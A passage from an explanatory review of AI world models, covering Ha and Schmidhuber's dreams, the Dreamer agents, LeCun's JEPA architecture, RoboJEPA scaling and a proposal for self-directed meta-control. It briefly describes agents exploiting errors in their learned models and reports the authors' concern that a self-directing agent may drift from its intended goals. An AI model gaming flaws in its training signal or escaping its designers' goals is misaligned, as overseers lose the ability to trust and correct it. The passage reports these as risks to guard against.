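An agent also couldn't have found the best temperature from its dream scores, which were highest at 0.10, so someone had to test the controllers in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber never trained the same controller in the real game, so the experiment doesn't show how training in the dream compares with training there.

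In *Dropout's Dream Land*, Wellmer and Kwok (2021) could not reproduce the temperature results, so they tried a different defence, applying domain randomisation to a learned simulator. At every step they switched off a random selection of M's units, so that C practised in a very large number of slightly different dreams. C then scored 933 in the real Doom game, compared with 849 after practising in an ordinary dream. In a slightly modified version of the car-racing game, with all practice now in the dream, the method raised its score from 399 to 625.

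M's predictions for car racing were less accurate when it trained this way, so the improvement came from the variety of the dreams, not a better model. Switching off units helped only if M had also trained with some units off. Otherwise the dreams no longer resembled the game, and the Doom score was 339.

Each of these altered dreams lasted a single step, so C could not identify it and adapt. When the same units stayed off for a whole episode, which is closer to task diversity, C did somewhat worse in both games.

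### From Dreamer to Dreamer 4

Ha and Schmidhuber point out two limits that later systems had to deal with. V learned without any information about the task, so it reproduced the brick pattern on Doom's walls but missed important tiles on the racetrack. Random play collects enough training data only for simple games, because it never reaches the later parts of a difficult one. They suggested repeating the process, with each improved agent collecting new data for the model.

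The Dreamer agents work this way. The first, from 2019, described each moment with continuous numbers, while DreamerV2 (2020) and DreamerV3 used discrete categories. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which has a world model, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. All three train while the agent plays. This partly protects the agent from exploiting errors in its model, because a trick that works in the model but fails in the real game becomes new training data.

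The world model updates its memory h and describes the current moment twice:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t), a prediction made before seeing frame x_t

z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t), a description made after seeing it

Training mainly moves the prediction towards the description, and to a lesser extent makes the description easier to predict. The model could make prediction trivial by describing every frame identically, so training also requires it to reconstruct each frame and predict the reward.

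DreamerV3 uses its world model to train a policy. The actor practises on imagined sequences of 16 steps, and the critic estimates the reward that would come later. In the real game, the actor chooses each move without simulating any futures.

DreamerV3 outperformed many specialised methods on more than 150 tasks, including robot control and Atari games, using the same settings for all of them. One reason is that it shrinks large numbers before predicting them, using sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1). A reward of 1 becomes 0.7 and a reward of 1,000 becomes 6.9, so the same settings work for games with very different scoring. On a set of 3D tasks, it performed better after 100 million frames than two earlier agents did after a billion, though those agents were not designed to learn from limited data.

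DreamerV3 was also the first agent to collect diamonds in the building game Minecraft without human examples or a specially arranged series of tasks. A player must first gather materials and craft a series of tools, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. The agents used simplified controls for crafting and breaking blocks.

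Dreamer 4 learned without practising in the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained this transformer-based system, which has 2 billion parameters, on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The model predicts a frame's latent representation by starting from random noise and removing it in four passes, which is fast enough for a person to play inside the model in real time.

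After learning to predict the recordings, the model learned to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards. It then improved its policy through reinforcement learning on simulated play. Two precautions made it harder for the policy to exploit the model's errors. The model's predictions could depend on the agent's actions but not the agent's goal, and a penalty kept the policy close to human behaviour.

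Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 hour-long episodes and an iron pickaxe, which is an earlier step, in 29 per cent. It used ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, but the researchers gave it the intermediate tasks in order. Training in imagination worked better than imitation alone, especially for the harder items. The diamond figure can't be compared directly with DreamerV3's, which is based on how many agents found at least one diamond during long training in the game.

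A person playing inside the model completed 14 of 16 test tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. But Hafner and colleagues call their model "far from a full clone of the game". Its memory covers less than ten seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves.

### How these models scale

Hafner and colleagues compared six sizes of DreamerV3, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, on two environments. Larger models scored higher and needed less experience.

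Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, found that the benefit of scale varies widely when data is scarce. Kim trained transformer world models on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of recorded play from each. The single-game models had 2 to 96 layers and roughly 6 million to 300 million parameters.

| Effect of a larger model on prediction | Number of games | Example |
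|---|---|---|
| Worse beyond a moderate size | 6 | Amidar |
| Worse at first, then better | 2 | Pong |
| Better throughout | 12 | Assault |
| Little change beyond a small size | 6 | Freeway |

The second pattern is called double descent. A model just large enough to fit its training data exactly also fits the noise in that data, while a much larger one can learn a smoother solution. Kim thinks the models in the first group never became large enough for this to happen. That explanation is doubtful, because the Amidar models already fitted their training data almost perfectly with four layers.

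Kim then trained a single model on all 26 games, in sizes up to 1.2 billion parameters. Once the model was large enough to fit the training data, making it larger did not worsen its predictions in any game. Variety seems to protect a large model from overfitting. Similarly, the Adaptive Agent gained more from size when it had more tasks. But the unified model also had 26 times as much data as each single-game model, and Kim reports only preliminary evidence that the effect remains when the total amount of training is fixed.

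At equal size, the single-game models still predicted better in the four games Kim compared, so any benefit from learning 26 games together didn't make up for sharing parameters among them. Kim also trained agents only inside the best single-game models. Their median score was 0.77, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the agent that supplied the recordings scores 1. The agent that supplied the recordings had learned from up to 100 million steps in each real game, so the full system needed far more than two hours of experience.

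All these models learn to reconstruct images. Researchers have also measured scaling in models that predict only latent representations. *RoboJEPA* (2026) tests a scaling law for robot models of this kind with up to 8 billion parameters.

### General methods and specialised agents

DreamerV3 is a general learning method, but it doesn't produce a general agent, because it trains new networks for every task. An agent trained on Minecraft is no better prepared for an Atari game. Hafner and colleagues leave training a single world model across domains to future work. Kim's unified model is a step in that direction, but nobody has shown that an agent can learn to play all 26 games inside it, let alone a game missing from its training data.

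Dreamer 4 shows some transfer within one game. In one experiment, it received the players' actions only for Minecraft's ordinary world. It could still predict the effects of actions in two other worlds, achieving about 80 per cent of the benefit of having the actions for all three. However, its training included videos of those two worlds, and an earlier model trained without such videos did poorly in one of them. Dreamer 4 had learned to apply known controls in worlds included in its training videos, which is much easier than learning new rules.

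Practice in a world model could even become harmful if the rules of the real environment changed. If monsters in the real game began to throw curved fireballs, an agent training in the old model would keep practising against straight ones until new experience corrected the model. None of the main experiments tested this.

The results also don't clearly favour a designed architecture over scaling. In 2018 the three parts were separate networks, but in Dreamer 4 one transformer predicts frames, actions, rewards and values. It is pretrained on recordings, much as a language model is pretrained on text. The most relevant comparison is with Gemma 3, a model trained on far more text and images. When both were trained to imitate Minecraft players, the Dreamer 4 model did better, which suggests that learning to predict video helps a model learn to act. But Dreamer 4's pretraining recordings were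 of Minecraft, so a fairer test would first train Gemma 3 on the same recordings.

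## LeCun's architecture and prediction in abstract representations

DreamerV3 trains inside its world model, then plays the real game without using the model to look ahead. Yann LeCun proposes an agent that uses its world model whenever it faces an unfamiliar decision, comparing the likely results of several actions before choosing one. He also thinks the model should predict only an abstract description of what will happen, not everything a camera would record.

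### The six modules

The design comes from *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper without experiments. It divides an agent into six modules:

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from the sensors |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors missed and predicts how actions will change the state |
| Cost | Gives each state a number for how bad it is |
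| Actor | Proposes sequences of actions and looks for one with a low total cost |
| Short-term memory | Stores past, present and predicted states with their costs |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules to the current task |

Ha and Schmidhuber's V and M correspond roughly to perception and the world model, but their controller C chose each action directly, without planning.

The cost of a state s has two parts:

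C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which measures what is bad for the agent right now. Meta AI's summary of the design, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), lists damage to the agent and breaches of hard-coded limits on its behaviour as examples. Designers fix the intrinsic cost permanently because an agent that could change it might drift towards bad behaviour. TC is the critic, a network that learns to predict future intrinsic costs.

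Most reinforcement learning agents have to try actions to find out which ones bring a reward. LeCun's agent contains its own cost function, so it can calculate how a different action would change the predicted cost before acting.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose the agent is driving towards an icy bend at 60 km/h. With invented costs, LeCun's planning procedure would go like this:

1. The configurator sets the task, which is to get home safely. Perception estimates the current state, s[0], including the car's speed, its distance from the bend and the ice.
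2. The actor proposes two actions: keep the same speed, then turn.
3. The world model predicts the result of each action in turn, using s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). In s[1] the car enters the bend at 60 km/h, and in s[2] it skids.
4. The cost module scores the predicted states at 0 and 10, a total of 10.
5. The actor tries braking before the turn. The car now stays on the road but loses time, and the two states cost 1 each, a total of 2.
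6. The actor finds nothing cheaper, so it brakes. It carries out only this first action, then looks at the road again and makes a new plan.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs, which later serve to train the critic.

Engineers call this model-predictive control and have used it for decades. LeCun's version differs in that the agent learns the world model and part of the cost function from data.

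In step 5, the actor can calculate which change in braking would reduce the total cost fastest, because all the modules are differentiable. LeCun accepts that this may fail where a tiny change in the action changes the outcome abruptly, as it might on ice. The actor would then need another kind of search, such as the tree search that game-playing programs use.

Planning every action would be slow, so the agent also has a policy that learns to copy the planner's choices. After planning its way around enough icy bends, the agent would brake without simulating anything. LeCun compares the two modes to the fast and slow thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described.

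### Planning at several levels

LeCun proposes a stack of world models in which the higher ones predict further ahead in less detail, because people don't plan a journey one muscle movement at a time. Schmidhuber also criticized his own 1990 design for planning in such small steps.

In an April 2026 lecture, LeCun gives the example of someone in an office at New York University who wants to reach Paris. At the top level of planning, the cost function is the distance to Paris, and the plan is to go to the airport. A body cannot do that in a single action, so reaching the airport becomes the goal of the level below, where the cost function is the distance to the airport. The plan at that level is to go down to the street and take a taxi. Further levels would plan how to stand up and open the door.

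A plan must also allow for events the agent can't predict. If each step can turn out in two ways, a 20-step plan has over a million possible outcomes, and the actor can examine only some of them. A high-level plan needs fewer steps, so it has fewer possible outcomes.

The proposal is weakest in explaining how an agent would learn to divide up a task. LeCun calls the configurator "the most mysterious" module and leaves open how it would find useful subgoals. In a later proposal with Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik, he assigns control to a separate system.

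### The arguments against language models

LeCun thinks text contains too little of what people learn from the physical world. In the April lecture, he estimates that a four-year-old has seen slightly more data than a language model has read. He assumes that the child has been awake for 16,000 hours and that 2 million optic nerve fibres each carry about one byte a second, and he compares the total with 3 × 10¹³ tokens of 3 bytes each.

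But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because what we see changes little from one moment to the next and LeCun's own design discards most of the detail. His video model V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, and still can't do most of what the child can. His better argument, in the 2022 paper, is that much common sense appears in no text. But that is a reason to add other kinds of data, and developers already train many language models on images.

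LeCun's best-known example is the teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems need millions of examples and simulated trials. Meta AI's summary attributes the difference to what the teenager already knows, for instance that snow is slippery. The teenager therefore starts those 20 hours after years of other learning, just as a language model learns from a few examples after pretraining. The example shows that today's machines lack a teenager's knowledge of the physical world, but not that this knowledge has to sit in a separate module.

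LeCun also argues that a system can't predict continuous data, such as video, in full detail. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but no model can list every possible next frame. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview by James Manyika of Google, he says that cutting video into tokens and predicting those "doesn't work that well". Early systems that predicted a single future frame produced a blurred average of the possible frames.

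Newer video models avoid much of the blur by generating one plausible future at a time. Dreamer 4 does this well enough to train an agent that sometimes finds diamonds in Minecraft, so the claim in LeCun's lecture that such models "simply do not work" with continuous data is too strong. The weaker claim that realistic video is not enough for reliable planning has better support. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 200 papers on world models and found that some models can now replace a conventional simulator for particular uses. But objects still appear or vanish without cause, and the same action can have different results at different times. Only 6 of the 163 systems examined let a program look up the state of objects or physical quantities while the simulation runs.

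A fourth complaint is that language models don't search for answers. The 2022 paper says that giving such a model a new goal is "essentially impossible", which no longer fairly describes systems that take on a new goal with every prompt. In the interview with Manyika, LeCun accepts that some systems generate many candidate answers and pick the best, but he calls this a very primitive search and says such systems are no longer pure language models. He wants systems to search among abstract representations, not words. Yet the Qwen model that predicted the results of its own commands was already using a world model of sorts in text. Experiments could test whether searching in text is worse, but the JEPA experiments described below don't compare the two.

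The evidence better supports LeCun's claim in the same interview that developers can't train a language model for every question, and that it may fail badly on unusual ones. Xi and colleagues found something similar in agents, which improved far more in the environment they trained in than in others. More varied training reduces the problem, but nobody has shown that it eliminates it.

### Do errors compound?

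In talks, LeCun has also argued that a language model's mistakes multiply as its answer gets longer. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 0.37. With n = 1,000 it is about 1 in 23,000.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. Neither is true of a model that can run its program, read the error message and try again. If it corrects 95 per cent of its errors, the effective error rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0005, and the probability of success rises to 95 per cent over 100 steps and 61 per cent over 1,000.

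The uncorrected formula is hard to reconcile with what models do in 2026. LeCun himself accepts in his lecture that AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining a proof, a 5,000-token proof would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. Models trained with reinforcement learning may work through thousands of steps before they answer, so either they very rarely make errors that would ruin the answer, or they correct many of them. The argument still has some force for long tasks where mistakes go unnoticed until it is too late to correct them.

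It applies to LeCun's design as well, because a planner feeds each predicted state back into the world model to get the next. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, prove a limit on how much worse than the best plan such a planner's choice can be:

Regret ≤ 2 × T × c × √R

T is the number of steps in the plan, R measures the model's error in training and c is a constant that depends on the environment. Doubling the length of the plan doubles the limit. The proof assumes an environment without randomness, and an upper limit doesn't show how large the regret will be. In practice, planners deal with the problem much as language models do, by acting, checking the result and planning again.

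### How JEPA works

JEPA is LeCun's method for learning a world model that ignores unpredictable detail. Take a video of a car approaching a fork in the road, x, and a video of the same car a few seconds later, y. Two encoders turn the videos into representations, and a predictor tries to get from one to the other:

s_x = Enc(x) and s_y = Enc(y)

ŝ_y = Pred(s_x, z)

Loss = D(ŝ_y, s_y)

D measures the distance between the predicted and actual representations. The input z represents information that can't be determined from x. For example, z could be 0 if the car goes left and 1 if it goes right. The encoders can keep the car's position and speed and discard details such as the leaves on the trees. When JEPA serves as a world model for an agent, the predictor also receives the agent's action.

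The latent representations in Ha and Schmidhuber's model and in DreamerV3 must contain enough information to reconstruct the image, including details such as the bricks in Doom's walls. JEPA doesn't reconstruct the image, so it doesn't need to store such details. But it may also discard information that is hard to predict and very important, such as a child about to run into the road. LeCun suggests also training the model to predict certain useful quantities, which requires someone to decide what is useful.

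Cui and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing what to predict. A small representation loses information, while a large one needs more data to learn well. Predicting the full input loses nothing but needs the most data. In their experiments, predicting representations was more robust than predicting the full input when observations were unpredictable or the planning task was hard.

### Collapse and its remedies

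If JEPA trains only on the loss above, it can learn representations that contain no information. Suppose both encoders output (0, 0, 0) for every video. The predictor can then output (0, 0, 0) too, which gives a loss of zero, the best possible score. Researchers call this collapse. A network that predicts the video itself can't collapse in this way, because training doesn't change the video.

The input z makes another shortcut possible. If z can hold as much information as s_y, the predictor can copy s_y from z without using x. LeCun proposes limiting the information z can hold, for example by allowing it only a few possible values.

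An older way to prevent collapse is to show the network mismatched pairs of videos and train it to give them a high loss. LeCun rejects this because the number of mismatched pairs needed may grow exponentially with the size of the representation. Researchers now mostly use one of the following methods instead.

**A slowly updated target network.** Only the encoder for x learns from the loss. The encoder for y is a copy whose parameters follow at a distance:

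θ_target ← m × θ_target + (1 − m) × θ

With m = 0.999, the copy moves a thousandth of the way towards the learning encoder at each update, so the network can't quickly shift the target to suit its predictions. V-JEPA uses this method. It works in practice, but *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is poorly understood in theory, since it doesn't in general minimise any well-defined objective.

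**Variance and covariance penalties.** The VICReg method computes two penalties on the representations of a batch of examples. The first applies to any number in the representation that barely varies from one example to the next, which rules out a constant output. The second applies to numbers that rise and fall together. Without it, the encoder could avoid the first penalty by repeating one useful number many times.

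SIGReg pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution, which looks like a round cloud that is densest at its centre. The shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions is hard to check directly, so the method projects the points onto random lines (1,024 in LeWorldModel) and tests whether they form a bell curve along each line. By a 1936 theorem, a cloud that passes this test on every possible line has the right shape overall. A collapsed encoder fails on every line because it puts all its points in one spot.

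Researchers can also avoid the problem by freezing a pretrained encoder. The target then stays fixed, but the world model never learns to represent anything the encoder misses.

### V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel

Researchers at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 by hiding parts of videos and having it predict the representations of the missing parts. They then used a small set of robot recordings without task labels to train a predictor that takes a robot's actions into account. To set the robot a task, they gave it a picture of the desired result, and the system searched for actions whose predicted outcome had a representation close to that of the picture. *RoboJEPA* reports that this let a Franka robot arm handle objects with no training on the particular task. Most of what the system learned about the world came from watching video, as LeCun had hoped.

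LeWorldModel, which LeCun co-wrote, tests how small and simple such a system can be. Maes and colleagues trained the encoder and predictor together from raw images, with no rewards and only two terms in the loss:

Loss = prediction error + 0.1 × SIGReg penalty

PLDM, the earlier system closest to LeWorldModel, needed seven loss terms and was less stable to train. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on a single GPU in a few hours. It plans by sampling many action sequences, keeping those it predicts will end nearest the goal, and sampling new ones similar to them.

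The researchers compared it with PLDM and with DINO-WM, whose frozen encoder had trained on about 124 million images. All the tasks were simulations:

| Task | Result for LeWorldModel |
|---|---|
| Push a block into position (2D) | Better than both |
| Move a two-jointed arm to a target (2D) | Better than both |
| Move a cube with a robot arm (3D) | Slightly worse than DINO-WM |
| Walk between two rooms (2D) | Worse than both |

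Maes and colleagues suggest that the 3D scene was harder for a small encoder to learn. The poor result on the simplest task may come from SIGReg, which forces the representations to fill many dimensions even when the environment has few.

LeWorldModel planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, because it encodes each image with about 200 times fewer tokens. When the two systems had the same amount of computation for planning, LeWorldModel also did better on the cube task. None of the systems in the comparison predicted images, so the experiment doesn't test LeCun's claim that predicting representations works better than predicting images.

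The team also tested whether the model had learned some physics. Its prediction error jumped when an object teleported, but the rise was smaller and not statistically significant when an object changed colour. An agent could use such a jump as a sign that the rules of its environment had changed. LeWorldModel doesn't do this, since its parameters stay fixed while it plans. It also plans only a short way ahead and needs recordings that cover most of what can happen in its environment.

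### RoboJEPA and scale

Researchers at Meta and in Montreal published RoboJEPA in October 2026 to find out how JEPA world models improve with size. They trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 datasets from 12 kinds of robot. The data included 15,022 hours of video, 6,692 of them with a record of the robot's actions. Every predictor used the same frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2.1.

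The prediction error in unfamiliar scenes followed a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. The γ term lets the exponent change as compute grows, so the curve can bend. *RoboJEPA* fitted the law to models with up to 2 billion parameters, and the law predicted the errors of the larger ones more accurately than an ordinary power law did.

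For scenes with a real robot, the published constants give an error of roughly 0.29 at 10²⁰ operations and 0.23 at 10²². E is about 0.22, so the largest models are close to the limit for this data and training method. The team concludes that further progress will probably need more, and more varied, recordings of robots, not just more parameters, a conclusion similar to Chinchilla's.

Skills appeared in a regular order as compute grew. In simulation, models could move the arm to a target after about 10²⁰ operations and do so while holding an object after about 3 × 10²⁰. They began to move around obstacles at about 10²¹ and to push objects towards a target at about 10²².

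At first, a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion on the obstacle task. The advantage of larger models became clear only after the team changed the last phase of training, so that models practised predicting ten steps ahead instead of two and saw sharper images. Scaling also depended on the encoder, since the predictors hadn't scaled well with the original V-JEPA 2.

The team then tested the models on a real robot arm. The table shows their success rates in per cent, along with those of two models that turn images and written instructions directly into actions.

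| Model | Goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Picture | 60 | 30 | 21 |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67 | 50 | 27 |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22 | 12 | 40 |
| π0.5 | Text | 5 | 0 | 53 |

The comparison is inexact because the π models had extra training on this type of robot and received their goals in words. They did best at picking and placing, the most common task in that training. RoboJEPA performed more evenly across the tasks but failed at picking and placing nearly three times out of four, after far more than 20 hours of recorded practice. It also took several seconds to plan, even with multiple GPUs.

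RoboJEPA makes LeCun's approach look less like an alternative to scaling. Its predictor is a transformer that learns to predict what comes next, and it improves predictably with compute. It differs from a language model in what it predicts and how it chooses actions. Nobody has yet trained a JEPA and an image-predicting world model on the same robot data with the same compute, which would show whether predicting abstract representations works better than predicting images.

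RoboJEPA and LeWorldModel also leave out much of the 2022 design, including the configurator, the critic and planning at more than one level. They have perception, a world model, a search over actions and a very simple cost function, the distance from a goal image.

### AMI Labs

LeCun is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which has raised over a billion dollars. He says in his April 2026 lecture that the company wants to build agents that remember, plan at several levels, take on new tasks without training and stay within safety limits. In the long run, it aims to become "the main provider of intelligent systems".

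Many of the customers LeCun has in mind are in industry. A modern jet engine, for example, has more than 1,000 sensors, and a world model of the engine could predict the effect of changing a setting. Industry is a sensible place to start because sensor readings are continuous and noisy, and language models have little text about them to learn from.

The lecture credits members of the AMI team with several of the main methods in the field, including V-JEPA and SIGReg. But V-JEPA and much of RoboJEPA came from Meta, and LeWorldModel lists universities and a Samsung laboratory as affiliations. The best public evidence for the approach therefore shows little of what the company itself has built. LeCun has set a high standard for publishing, saying in LeCun and Manyika that an advance nobody publishes isn't research.

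LeCun's views have changed little since 2022. The slides of *Objective-Driven AI Systems* (LeCun, 2023) show the same six modules, and his 2026 lecture still presents a complete modular architecture as a long-term vision. In the lecture, he advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models. He doesn't doubt that machines will one day match people in every field, but he told Manyika that this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs. Hassabis partly agrees, since he also thinks big ideas may be missing. They differ more over how much of the present approach will remain.

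## A proposal to join world models, action and meta-control

LeCun's 2022 design didn't explain how an agent would learn to direct its own modules, and it didn't call for environments whose rules change. In March 2026 he returned to these gaps in a position paper with the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* argues for combining a designed architecture with training in changing environments.

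### Learning that engineers do for the machine

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik argue that today's AI systems don't really learn for themselves. Engineers collect and filter the data, decide the order of the training stages, choose what to reward at each stage and watch the measurements for problems. According to the paper, a model learns "essentially nothing" after its release, and users have to adapt it through prompts or further training. An animal, by contrast, chooses what to focus on, switches between watching and trying things out, and notices when it is doing badly.

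*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) makes a similar criticism, contrasting deployed AI with a physician who improves with every patient. It adds that current systems keep no record of what they have and haven't experienced, so they can't judge where their competence ends.

"Essentially nothing" is too strong if adapting within the context counts as learning. The newsletter Interconnects argues that language models already pick up subtle context extremely fast and will do much better once people supply more of it. It also quotes Chollet asking Patel how adapting to a new task differs from learning on the fly, since the two sounded the same to him. Dupoux and colleagues regard current methods of adapting after deployment as minor variations on a rigid system, compared with a child who learns a whole language. Their complaint is more convincing when applied to control, because developers still decide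 what a model trains on and how, however well it uses its context.

### Systems A, B and M

System A learns from observation. It includes world models such as JEPA, which can learn from huge amounts of video but depend on whatever recordings they get. System B learns from action, mainly through reinforcement learning, and needs a great deal of trial and error to learn what works.

System A and System B can help each other. System A can predict the results of actions, which shortens System B's search, and its prediction errors can serve as a reward for exploring. System B can collect better data for System A, either deliberately, by looking at something System A predicts poorly, or as a by-product of pursuing a goal. The Dreamer agents already combine the two in games, but engineers fixed in advance how each part learns and when it acts.

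System M, for meta-control, would take over those decisions. It handles no images and issues no motor commands. Instead it follows a policy of its own:

π(a_M | s_M)

Here s_M is a small set of internal signals, and a_M is a choice of which connections to open or close between System A, System B and a memory of past episodes. Some signals, such as prediction error or uncertainty, come from the other systems. Others come from the body, such as pain or low energy, or from built-in detectors for important events, such as a face looking straight at the agent. System M can also switch each system between learning and running without learning. During sleep, for example, an animal shuts off its senses and muscles while it replays memories and learns from them.

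The split between A and B is about what a system learns from, whereas Kahneman's split between fast and slow thinking, which LeCun used in 2022, is about how a mind reaches an answer. A system could learn from actions it takes by reflex or from actions it has carefully planned.

Dupoux and colleagues propose that System M's rules stay fixed throughout the agent's life. They admit that this may seem extreme, since people learn new ways of learning at school. They reply that a fixed rule such as "attend to teachers and learn from what they show you" can already produce such learning.

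### One example: learning to open a jar

Dupoux and colleagues use imitation to show why an agent needs to switch between ways of learning. Suppose a child learns to unscrew a jar by watching a parent. In the table, the two columns after the stage column follow their account of imitation. The last column applies their general scheme, because Dupoux and colleagues don't write out System M's rules for this case.

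| Stage | System A | System B | System M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play | Learns what different hand movements do | Tries out movements | Sends System B's experience to System A, and System A's prediction errors back as a reward |
| Watching | Works out what the parent is doing | Turns the eyes and head towards the parent | Responds to the parent's gaze by pausing play and having System A learn from what it sees |
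| Imitating | Translates the parent's movements into the child's own | Tries to open the jar | Returns to watching or play if the attempts keep failing |

The translation is the hard part, because the child sees the parent's hands from outside, and they are larger and stronger than the child's own. It is even harder for a robot with two metal fingers. Engineers often avoid the problem through teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot directly and so supplies the correct motor commands. Teleoperation limits how many skills a robot can learn and how quickly and nimbly it can move. A robot that could switch between watching people and practising might learn from ordinary video instead.

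### Evolution and a lifetime

The three systems are hard to start from scratch because System A needs the data that System B collects, System B needs System A's predictions, and System M needs reliable signals from both. Animals avoid this problem because they are born with much of their nervous system already organised. Dupoux and colleagues want to give machines a similar start through meta-learning, with evolution as the outer loop and one lifetime as the inner loop.

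A set of numbers, φ, plays the part of the agent's genes. It determines the starting state of Systems A and B and the whole of System M:

A₀, B₀, M = Init(φ)

During its lifetime, the agent then learns in its environment, Env:

A_{i+1}, B_{i+1} = Update(M, A_i, B_i, Env)

M has no index because it never changes within a lifetime. At the end of the lifetime, a fitness function scores the agent's performance over its whole life, and the outer loop adjusts φ to improve that score. MAML's outer loop learns only a starting point, whereas this one must also determine when the agent should learn, from what, and by what rule. People would design only the fitness function and the environments.

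### Why System M needs a changing world

Dupoux and colleagues suggest an evolutionary curriculum in which environments become more diverse and less predictable with each generation. Early agents could survive with simple versions of all three systems, which would then develop together. Behaviour learned in simple environments would give System M something to control before the environments became harder.

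They also say that training a robust System M requires non-stationary dynamics, but they give little argument for this. One can be made from the earlier experiments. If the jar always opened the same way and the parent always demonstrated it at the same age, a fixed timetable of playing, watching, imitating and then ceasing to learn would work as well as any switch. Evolution would not favor a System M that reads prediction errors. Similarly, Lange and Sprekeler's agents never learned to explore in conditions where exploring brought no benefit. A switch becomes useful when lids start to turn the other way at unpredictable times, because the agent must then notice that its old habit has failed and return to learning.

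A fixed System M can handle such changes, just as a thermostat can respond to the weather without changing its own rule. But it has to distinguish a change of rules from noise, since both raise prediction error. "Unpredictable" environments therefore need to contain both, in varying amounts, or evolution could produce a System M that confuses them. Even then, it might not handle kinds of change that were absent from the environments in which it evolved.

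### What stands in the way

Nobody has built the full system. Dupoux and colleagues call their design a blueprint and report no experiments.

The training scheme would take a great deal of computation because a whole lifetime gives the outer loop only one data point. They expect it to need millions of simulated lifetimes, each with millions of observations. A million lifetimes of a million observations each would total 10¹² observations, slightly fewer than the number of tokens Chinchilla trained on. But these lifetimes would be short, since a million observations at one a second last less than 12 days. If each lifetime matched the 16,000 waking hours in LeCun's estimate for a four-year-old, a million of them would take about 1.8 million years of simulated experience, roughly 140 times as much as the robot hand needed for the Rubik's cube. The simulator would also have to be realistic, run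 much faster than real time and include other agents worth imitating.

Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learners with a broad range of skills are probably decades away. They also see simpler uses for their approach, as an extension of adaptive control, the engineering of machines that adjust to changing conditions. Hassabis's forecast of AGI within two to three years doesn't directly contradict their timeline, since a system could do most human work without learning the way a child does.

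*The Evaluation Trap* (2026), a critique of how AI researchers design their tests, accepts the diagnosis but argues that both the architecture and the proposed evaluation leave out part of the problem they are meant to address. One reason to agree is that, under the training scheme, the engineers who used to choose the data and training stages would instead choose the environments, their order and the fitness function. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, reserves its most advanced stage for systems that also revise their own evolution process. Dupoux and colleagues don't ask for that, so some of the learning would remain outsourced to the engineers.

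They identify another risk in the gap between the two loops. Evolution selects for fitness, but an agent spends its lifetime following internal signals such as curiosity, which can mislead it in a new environment. They compare this to addiction in animals. An agent that controls its own learning is also harder to keep to its intended goals, so they suggest that people should be able to audit and constrain System M.

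The scheme may also not need three separate systems. An outer loop could shape one undivided network, and Wang and colleagues' recurrent network learned to adjust its own learning rate to volatility without a designed controller. Adjusting a learning rate is a much smaller achievement than deciding when to watch, practise or sleep, but the result means that success with an evolutionary curriculum would be evidence that changing environments help, not necessarily that the architecture does. A fair test would compare the architecture with an undivided network of the same size trained in the same environments.

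### Partial versions inside a network

In *TFGN*, Ganguli (2026) describes what he calls the first working version of Systems A and M in a language model. He trained a model of about 398 million parameters on a billion tokens each of prose, Python code and mathematics, in that order. An added layer predicted the network's own next state, used the prediction error to scale its updates, and froze part of its state once training had settled. After the last stage, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on the earlier subjects was on average 1.1 per cent higher than just after it had trained on them. The increase was 6.0 per cent in an earlier version without the added layer, so Ganguli reports an 81 per cent reduction in forgetting.

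Part of that improvement came from another change to the network. The reduction was 71 per cent compared with a version that had this change but no added layer. The system is also a narrow reading of the proposal, because its "System A" predicts the network itself rather than the world, there is no System B, and Ganguli still chose the subjects. He doesn't publish the mechanism, so other researchers can't check the result by rebuilding the system.

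*AutoHebb* (2026) implements a small version of the two loops, though it isn't based on the proposal. Its outer loop uses gradient descent to find fixed connections. In the inner loop, other connections change during an episode by a Hebbian rule, which adjusts a connection according to the activity of the units it joins. This goes further than RL², whose connections all stay fixed while it learns a task. *AutoHebb* doesn't include a controller that chooses between observing and acting.

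### Meta-control in the software around a model

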